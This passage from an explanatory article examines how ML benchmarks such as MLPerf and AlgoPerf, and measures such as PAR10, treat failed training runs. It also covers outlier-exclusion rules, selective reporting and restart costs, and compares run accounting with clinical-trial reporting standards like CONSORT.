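The rule for the language model is therefore the most lenient. A recipe that fails one time in five would usually pass with three runs but almost never pass with 40. This matters less here than in a comparison of methods, because all the competitors train the same network and should fail about equally often.

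Mattson and colleagues also set some targets slightly below the best published scores so that runs would reach them consistently. They did not set the targets much lower because accuracy varies more between runs early in training, which would make the times noisier.

MLPerf's reference convergence check deals with the opposite problem, runs that finish suspiciously soon. The organisers record how many epochs the reference version of each network needs. Under MLPerf's submission rules, these figures are due 12 weeks before the deadline. Dell describes them as a lower limit for valid submissions. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, the organisers scale a result that converged in fewer epochs up to the expected number. If the reference needs 40 epochs and a submitter's runs average 36 epochs and 90 minutes, the published time would be about 100 minutes. Submitters therefore gain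 nothing from lucky seeds or from undisclosed changes that make the network learn faster. Slow times caused by unlucky seeds are not adjusted.

MLCommons' page explains the trimming but not how MLPerf treats failed runs, so someone who reads only the results table cannot tell whether any of the runs behind an 11-minute result failed. Readers can find this out from the logs, which submitters must supply for every run and MLPerf publishes.

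Related benchmarks give submitters more freedom. *MLPerf HPC* (2021), a version for scientific computing, specifies a number of runs "to convergence". Read literally, this lets a submitter replace a failed run with a new one. MLCommons' *Science Benchmark Policy Draft (Training)* (2021) includes an optional test in which many copies of a network train at once and timing ends when the last one finishes. Submitters may leave slow copies out of the calculation as long as enough remain, and every copy they report must have converged.

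### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, compares training algorithms on fixed hardware, so a failed run is evidence about the algorithm. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) assign an infinite training time to any run that misses its target within a set time budget. They note that the budget would ideally be infinite, since a run that misses the target might have reached it later.

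Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the first competition. It used eight tasks, called workloads:

- predicting clicks on advertisements
- reconstructing MRI scans
- classifying images, with a ResNet and with a Vision Transformer
- recognising speech, with two networks
- predicting the properties of molecules
- translating text

The benchmark also included six altered versions of these workloads, for example with a different activation function. A time on a main workload counted only if the algorithm also trained the matching altered version fast enough.

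In the main contest, each algorithm got five trials per workload with different settings, such as the learning rate, and the fastest trial counted. The organisers ran this five-trial study five times with new seeds and took the median of the five best times. The result was finite only if at least three of the five studies reached the target. In a second contest, algorithms had to tune themselves, and each study had one trial with three times the time budget.

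Because each study has five trials, an algorithm can often get a finite time in the main contest even if most of its trials miss the target. If every trial on a workload had an independent one-in-five chance of reaching the target, the algorithm would have about an 80% chance of getting a finite time on that workload, compared with 6% if each study had only one trial.

AlgoPerf combines the workloads with a performance profile. Let r be an algorithm's time on a workload divided by the fastest algorithm's time. For each ratio τ from 1 to 4, the profile is

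ρ(τ) = share of workloads with r ≤ τ,

and the score is the area under this curve divided by 3, so that the maximum is 1. This is the same as giving each workload a credit of

max(0, (4 − r) / 3)

and averaging the credits. The fastest algorithm gets 1, one that takes twice as long gets 0.67, and one that takes four times as long gets 0. A missed target also gets 0, so a near miss and a crash in the first minute count the same.

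### How missed targets decided the 2025 ranking

No algorithm reached the target on every workload. In the main contest, 21% of all combinations of algorithm and workload ended without reaching the target, and another 3% stopped with an error before the first evaluation. Distributed Shampoo won. It scales its weight changes using information about how the gradients of different weights vary together, whereas Adam treats each weight separately. The baseline was a variant of Adam. The table shows the top eight of the 11 entries:

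| Algorithm | Workloads with a finite time (of 8) | Score | Average speed-up over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 7 | 0.778 | 27.9% |
| Schedule Free AdamW | 6 | 0.708 | 26.6% |
| Generalized Adam | 6 | 0.638 | 10.9% |
| Cyclic LR | 6 | 0.630 | 10.7% |
| NadamP | 6 | 0.591 | 3.4% |
| Baseline | 6 | 0.571 | 0% |
| Amos | 5 | 0.492 | 1.5% |
| CASPR Adaptive | 4 | 0.472 | 24.3% |

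The ranking exactly follows the number of finite times, including for the three entries below these. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two workloads and won mainly by missing fewer targets.

The ResNet workload shows how much can depend on one seed. Only Generalized Adam reached the target in at least three studies, and it used 97% of the time budget. If it had been 4% slower, it would have lost an eighth of a point and fallen from third to sixth, below the baseline. Distributed Shampoo, NadamP and the baseline each reached the target in at least one study and just missed it in others. If NadamP had reached it in three studies, even at the end of the time budget, its score would have risen to about 0.71, moving it from fifth to second. Kasimbeg and colleagues sensibly see these inconsistent results as a reason to use the median, but with the median, a small difference in reliability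 can still decide whether an algorithm gets any credit for the workload.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* calculates the speed-up column separately, with a milder penalty that counts a missed target as reached just as the budget ran out. By that measure CASPR Adaptive is third instead of eighth. On the advertising workload it stopped with an error before its first evaluation, but the calculation treats it as only 6% slower than the baseline because the baseline itself used 94% of the budget. On the molecule workload it was 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, which more than makes up for its failures. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore consider the speed-ups easier to understand but less meaningful than the scores.

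CASPR also affected the other entries' scores. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) points out that a performance profile depends on all the algorithms compared. The competition treated any time more than four times the fastest as a miss. CASPR was so fast on the altered molecule workload that five algorithms, including Schedule Free AdamW, missed the cutoff there and lost their times on the main molecule workload. Recalculating from the published times without CASPR gives Schedule Free AdamW a score of about 0.81 and Distributed Shampoo about 0.80. CASPR, in eighth place, therefore probably decided which of them won, although the published times are rounded and the gap is small. Dropping the molecule workload also puts Schedule Free AdamW first. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that removing any other single workload left the winners unchanged.

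The self-tuning algorithms missed targets even more often, in 37% of combinations. One entry, AdamG, missed every target and scored 0. Schedule Free AdamW won with 0.854, and only the baseline came close, with 0.819.

The level of the target also affects rankings. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) compared 13 self-tuning entries on nine workloads, including a new language model. Schedule Free AdamW won again. They then made every target easier by the same percentage. With targets 12% easier, the algorithm Muon rose from sixth place to first, because it had narrowly missed many of the original targets. Schedule Free AdamW did well at every level, and the scores changed less than the ranks.

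Those results do not show that Muon is the better algorithm, because the same percentage means different things on different workloads. With targets 10% easier, the baseline needed about 5% of its original time to reach the advertising target, but about 75% to reach the language model target.

### Ten times the time limit

Researchers who study algorithm selection face the same difficulty with programs that solve logic puzzles and scheduling problems. Each solver is fast on some problems and fails on others, so a selector predicts which one to run. The usual measure is PAR10 (penalised average runtime), which averages the time taken on each problem and counts an unsolved problem as ten times the time limit.

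*Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (Szeider, 2026) used PAR10 to compare selectors on 11 collections of problems. One collection has 1,367 logic problems and a limit of 1,200 seconds, so PAR10 counts a timeout as 12,000 seconds. Always running the solver with the best average gives an average PAR10 of 3,066 seconds. Solved problems take at most 1,200 seconds, so between 17% and 26% of the problems must have timed out. These timeouts contribute at least two-thirds of the average, and each extra percentage point of timeouts adds about 110 to 120 seconds. On this collection, PAR10 therefore measures how many problems a selector solves more than how quickly it solves them.

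The factor of ten is a convention. Because the penalty is a multiple of the limit, doubling the limit doubles the penalty for every problem that remains unsolved.

### What each rule rewards

The same five runs give very different results under these rules. Suppose the time limit is 20 minutes and the runs take 10, 10, 11 and 12 minutes with one failure. In the second and third cases, the slowest successful run fails too:

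| Rule | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of successful runs | 10.8 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Failed run counts as the time limit | 12.6 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Restart average | 15.8 | 23.7 | 40.0 |
| MLPerf's trimmed mean | 11.0 | none | none |
| Median, as in AlgoPerf's self-tuning contest | 11.0 | 11.0 | none |
| PAR10 | 48.6 | 86.2 | 124.0 |

Slow runs are the most likely to miss a limit on training, so the mean time of the successful runs falls as more runs fail. A method can do well on this mean by reaching the target only on easy seeds.

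Recording a failed run at the time limit treats a run that would never have converged like one that needed another minute. This favours fast, unreliable methods, especially when the limit is tight. The restart average is a fairer measure for someone who can detect a failure and try again, and it rewards methods whose failures take little time. It still depends on the limit. A researcher who stopped hopeless runs after 13 minutes would get 14.0 minutes instead of 15.8 in the first column.

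With the trimmed mean or the median, a few failed runs change a method's score little or not at all, but one failure beyond the limit leaves it with no score. Both therefore favor methods that are just reliable enough to get a score, and neither distinguishes a method that never fails from one that fails once in five runs.

Reliability affects PAR10 far more than speed does. When one of five runs fails, halving the time of the four successful runs lowers PAR10 only from 48.6 to 44.3 minutes. A method that reaches the target in 19 minutes on every run scores 19 minutes.

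## Rules for leaving runs out, and whether they are fair

The choice of rule matters as much for accuracy scores as it does for training times. In the example near the start, method A scored 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. Method B scored 83, 84, 84, 85 and 50, the last from a run that never learned the task. Seven common summaries of these ten scores put B ahead four times and A three times:

| Summary | A | B | Ahead | Question it answers |
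|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-run mean | 80.0 | 77.2 | A | What will one run score on average? |
| Converged-run mean | 80.0 | 84.0 | B | What will a working model score on average? |
| Median | 80 | 84 | B | What score do half the runs reach? |
| Mean of the middle three | 80.0 | 83.7 | B | What does a run score if luck is neither very good nor very bad? |
| Best run | 82 | 85 | B | What can someone get from five attempts? |
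| Worst run | 78 | 50 | A | How badly can one of five attempts go? |
| Success rate | 5/5 | 4/5 | A | How often does training work? |

The mean of the middle three, which MLPerf uses for sets of five training times, leaves out one failed run but not a second. If B's run at 83 had also got stuck at 50, this mean would drop from 83.7 to 72.7, while the median would stay at 84 until a third run failed. If each run has a 20% chance of failing, at least two of five runs fail in 26% of experiments and at least three in 6%. Reporting only the best run hides failures almost completely, because all five runs of B would fail in only about one in 3,000 experiments.

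### Why outlier rules miss failed runs

Some researchers drop any run that scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. With five runs, this rule can never drop anything.

Suppose one of n scores is a distance d below their mean. Distances above and below a mean cancel out, so the distances of the other n − 1 scores must add up to d in the upward direction. The sum of squared distances is smallest when those scores share the total equally, each lying d/(n − 1) above the mean. The sum of squares is then d² + d²/(n − 1), or d²n/(n − 1), and it cannot be lower. Dividing by n − 1 gives the variance s², so

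d ≤ s(n − 1)/√n.

With five runs, no run can be more than 4/√5, or 1.79, standard deviations from the mean. B's failed run is 27.2 points below the mean and the standard deviation is 15.2, which puts it almost exactly at that limit. Even a score of 0 would not cross it, because a worse score also raises the standard deviation.

Two failed runs hide each other even better. If k runs fail with the same score, the limit for each is √((n − k)(n − 1)/(kn)):

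| Runs | Limit for one failed run | Limit for each of two failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| 11 | 3.02 | 2.02 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 2.92 |

Van der Wal and colleagues used the two-standard-deviation rule with ten seeds per model size. On any one test, the rule could not have flagged two low runs at the same model size, so it helped that they checked four tests.

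Rules that leave out runs far from the mean catch failures only when failures are rare, and adding runs does not change this. If a fifth of the runs fail with the same score, that score is within two standard deviations of the mean however many runs there are, so a two-standard-deviation rule keeps the failed runs. A three-standard-deviation rule likewise keeps them once they make up a tenth of the runs.

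The quartile rule flags B's failed run, but if a second run had failed, the rule would flag neither, as in the earlier example where four of eight runs got stuck.

All these rules judge a run against other runs of the same method. A criterion based on the task, such as "no better than always guessing the most common class", works the same way whether one run fails or four do, and researchers can set it before training. If the task has no natural threshold, they can still do what Oskin did with the small language models. He excluded runs based on quality before calculating the score of interest, then reported every run.

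### How three recent papers handled failures

Park and Park (2026), in *HyQuRP*, retrained failed runs instead of removing them. Their model combines a simulated quantum circuit with a small neural network to recognise 3D objects from four to six points on their surface. They compared it with 11 other models in 12 settings, using seven seeds each, for 1,008 runs in total. The training loss did not fall in three runs. They repeated those runs at the neighbouring learning rates on a fixed grid, trying the lower one first, and saw no further failures.

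This rule is good in most respects, because it depends on the training loss, which any user can see, and it covered all 12 models. However, Park and Park introduced it after some runs had failed, and each repeated run has a different learning rate from the other runs it is averaged with.

The repeats hardly affect the main result. With five equally common classes, guessing scores 20%. If a failed run would have scored 20 and its replacement scored 65, the replacement adds 6.4 points to a seven-run average but only 0.5 points to a model's average over all its 84 runs. HyQuRP leads by 5.2 points overall, and even three repeats of its own runs could account for only about two of those points. The next four models average between 69.05 and 69.42, so a single repeat could have changed their order.

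The rule also removes only runs that learned nothing. Set-MLP, a version of the model without the quantum circuit, had a standard deviation of 11.8 points in one setting, while HyQuRP's never exceeded 2.5. If one Set-MLP run caused all of that spread, it scored about 40%, about 31 points below the other six. Its loss must have fallen, so the rule would not have removed it.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out whole comparisons in *ArchitectureIQ*, a benchmark that asks a language model to predict which of three training recipes will do best on an artificial dataset. They trained every recipe with ten seeds and kept a question only if every run finished with a finite loss and the winner's worst run beat the best run of both rivals. The benchmark has 500 such questions.

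A multiple-choice test needs one right answer, so some filter like this is reasonable, but it selects comparisons in which the seed hardly matters. If B's fifth run had scored 84, in line with the others, a question about A and B would have passed, because B's worst score (83) would have beaten A's best (82). The one failed run removes that question. The filter therefore tends to drop recipes that usually win but occasionally get stuck, though it can keep a recipe that gets stuck on every seed as a wrong answer.

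The strongest models answer about 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. The 76% figure applies to clear-cut comparisons, and Ren and colleagues call the benchmark a filtered collection. They warn that their criterion shows stability only over the ten seeds they ran. A recipe that fails one time in ten would complete ten runs without a failure 35% of the time.

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) keeps every run and reports three figures. In a signalling game, a sender with private information chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. The paper tests whether learning algorithms reach an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy. The strategies are small tables of probabilities, not neural networks, but some runs also never settle.

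For each algorithm, Sahitaj and colleagues ran 50 seeds. They give the share of runs that ended within 0.01 of an equilibrium, the average final distance over all runs, and the median number of rounds to get that close, over converged runs only. These are the results for a game with several equilibria in which the sender always sends the same signal, with starting points near one of them:

| Algorithm | Runs that converged | Average final distance, all runs | Median rounds, converged runs |
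|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 56% | 0.019 | 3 |
| Online mirror ascent | 52% | 0.020 | 11.5 |
| Optimistic mirror ascent | 48% | 0.020 | 9 |
| PPO | 88% | 0.060 | 29.5 |

PPO converged most often but has the largest average distance from an equilibrium. Its 44 converged runs can have added very little to that average, so its six failed runs must have ended at least 0.42 from an equilibrium on average. The 22 failed runs of projected gradient ascent averaged at most about 0.044, so many of them were near misses. These estimates require both the success rates and the average distances. The number of rounds is less useful for comparing PPO with the other algorithms, because one PPO round includes 512 games, while each of their rounds is a single calculation.

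Measuring convergence time only over converged runs can also make an algorithm look faster than it is. In a larger game with a mixed equilibrium, optimistic mirror ascent converged from 82% of random starting points, and the median time over those runs was 201 rounds. Counting all 50 runs, it took up to 400 rounds for half of them to converge. The failure rate also depends on the round limit. From starting points near the equilibrium, no run converged within 2,000 rounds, but all of them did when Sahitaj and colleagues extended the limit to 12,000.

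### How exclusions can favour one method

The most obvious danger is choosing the rule after seeing the scores, because both averages are legitimate and a researcher can pick the more favorable one without altering any scores. Suppose again that B fails 20% of the time. A researcher who hopes B will win can report the converged-run mean, which puts B ahead in practically every experiment. One who hopes A will win can report the all-run mean, which puts A ahead in the 67% of five-seed experiments where at least one run of B fails.

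Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, measured the effect of a similar freedom, that of choosing a statistical correction after seeing the results. Huang trained three image classifiers on each of three datasets, 50 times per combination, and used records from early in training to correct for some of the variation in final accuracy. A correction chosen in advance, based on the validation loss a third of the way through training, narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. Searching hundreds of recorded statistics for the one most closely related to final accuracy increased the variation in six of nine cases, because the search mostly picked up chance patterns.

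Huang adjusted scores rather than deleting runs, but an exclusion threshold picked from the scores can fit chance patterns in the same way. Huang recommends that researchers who choose an adjustment after looking at the outcomes call it exploratory and show the unadjusted interval beside the adjusted one. For exclusions, that means reporting the all-run mean next to the converged-run mean.

Huang also points out that training records can differ between models for real reasons, so fitting one correction to both models together can remove part of the difference under study. Likewise, whether a run's loss falls is partly an effect of the method, so a rule that removes every run with a flat loss also removes that effect.

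Applying an exclusion rule to only one method favors that method, even when no run has failed. Suppose two identical methods each have five runs with normally distributed scores. Dropping the lowest run of one method raises its expected average by 0.29 standard deviations. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.63 standard deviations, so the deletion creates a false advantage of nearly half a standard error. Researchers usually look hardest at the bad runs of their own method, and may not notice that a competing method's low score also came from a stuck run.

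Another danger is that researchers silently replace failed seeds. Yuan and Zobel write that some researchers choose seeds to optimise performance. They argue that this is defensible only if the same seed is known to work in practical use, where there are no labelled test data to check it. Publishing the list of seeds helps a little. Ren and colleagues used seeds 0 to 9, which left little room to swap any. Park and Park used 121, 831, 1557 and 2023 to 2026. Readers can't tell from that list whether any were swapped, but Park and Park did publish their code and results.

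Extra tuning can bias a comparison even if researchers leave out no runs. Failures often depend on the learning rate or the optimizer, so if researchers tune their own method until it stops failing but run the rival with its default settings, the rival will look unreliable. This effect can be large. In the BERT experiments, Mixout's lead on CoLA vanished once both methods used the corrected optimizer. The simplest protection is to give every model the same tuning options, as Park and Park did with three learning rates.

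### When removing failed runs is fair

The best defence of the converged-run mean is that a user can see a flat training loss and start again. The report should then include what the restarts cost. Every usable model needs at least one run. With probability p that run fails and the user needs another, with probability p² a third, and so on, so the average number of runs is

1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p).

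A user who notices a failure early pays less. If a failed run shows itself after a share c of the training, the average cost in full runs is

1 + cp/(1 − p).

The amount of training needed before a run can be judged varies a great deal. Dodge and colleagues could have stopped diverged BERT runs on CoLA after about a sixth of the training. For the small Pythia models, it took about 84% of the training to predict a run's final accuracy reliably.

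| Failure rate | Failed runs finish | Stopped after a sixth | Stopped after 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.67 | 4.36 |

These are averages, and some users will be unlucky. At a failure rate of 50%, one user in eight needs more than three runs.

In the example, B is worth the restarts. Training A twice instead and keeping the better model would give about 80.9 on average and use more compute.

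This depends on the user noticing the failures. Suppose the user catches a share r of B's failed runs, restarts those and keeps the rest by mistake. The share of failed models among those the user keeps is then

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If the user catches 90% of failures, 2.4% of the kept models are failures and the average score is 83.2. If the user catches only half, 11% are failures and the average is 80.2, barely above A's. A is the better choice if the user catches fewer than 47% of failures.

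A flat loss is easy to notice, but other failures are much harder to see. The arithmetic network that learned to read a 9 as 81 had low error, and the Greek-language run with poor logic scores had met the project's main aim. If researchers leave such runs out of the converged-run mean, no user could match that mean, because identifying the runs to discard requires the test answers.

### Clinical trials

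Random assignment makes the groups in a clinical trial alike on average. Dropping patients who stop treatment can undo this. If the sickest patients are more likely to stop one treatment, for example, dropping them makes that treatment look better than it is. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping every patient in their assigned group, much as the all-run mean keeps every training run.

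If patients do badly on one drug and their doctors add another, an intention-to-treat analysis normally still counts their outcomes in the original group, so it measures the policy of starting with that drug and changing course if necessary. Similarly, all 1,008 of Park and Park's planned runs have a result, and their averages describe a recipe that includes a second attempt when the loss stays flat.

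Leaving out failed runs differs from leaving patients out of a medical trial because a user can train another network, but a doctor cannot return a patient to the first day of the trial. The mean over converged runs, reported with the extra training that restarts require, therefore has a practical use with no close equivalent in medicine.

Machine learning papers could account for their runs the way clinical trials account for their patients. Under CONSORT, a reporting standard that many medical journals require, authors state how many people were in each group at the start, how many dropped out and why, and how many the analysis includes. A one-line equivalent for B would state that five runs were started, one was excluded because its loss stayed flat (score 50), and the other four were averaged.

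### Checklists and surveys

Conference checklists are less demanding than this. Under the 2024 NeurIPS checklist, authors should name the source of the variation behind an error bar, such as the initial weights or the data split, and avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. B's misleading error bar would pass, because every value in it is a possible accuracy.

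The NeurIPS checklist comes closest to addressing excluded runs in its section on computing resources. It asks authors to say whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, and gives failed experiments left out of the paper as an example. An author could answer yes without saying which method failed or how often. Pineau's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) asks for the exact number of training runs and an explanation of any excluded data, but the latter request applies to datasets.

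The surveys by Pawel and colleagues and by Pham and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is patchy. Yuan and Zobel add that testing with several seeds has become a convention, but many recent papers give only the average. A reader cannot tell from an average alone whether a run failed, and so cannot ask how the authors handled it.
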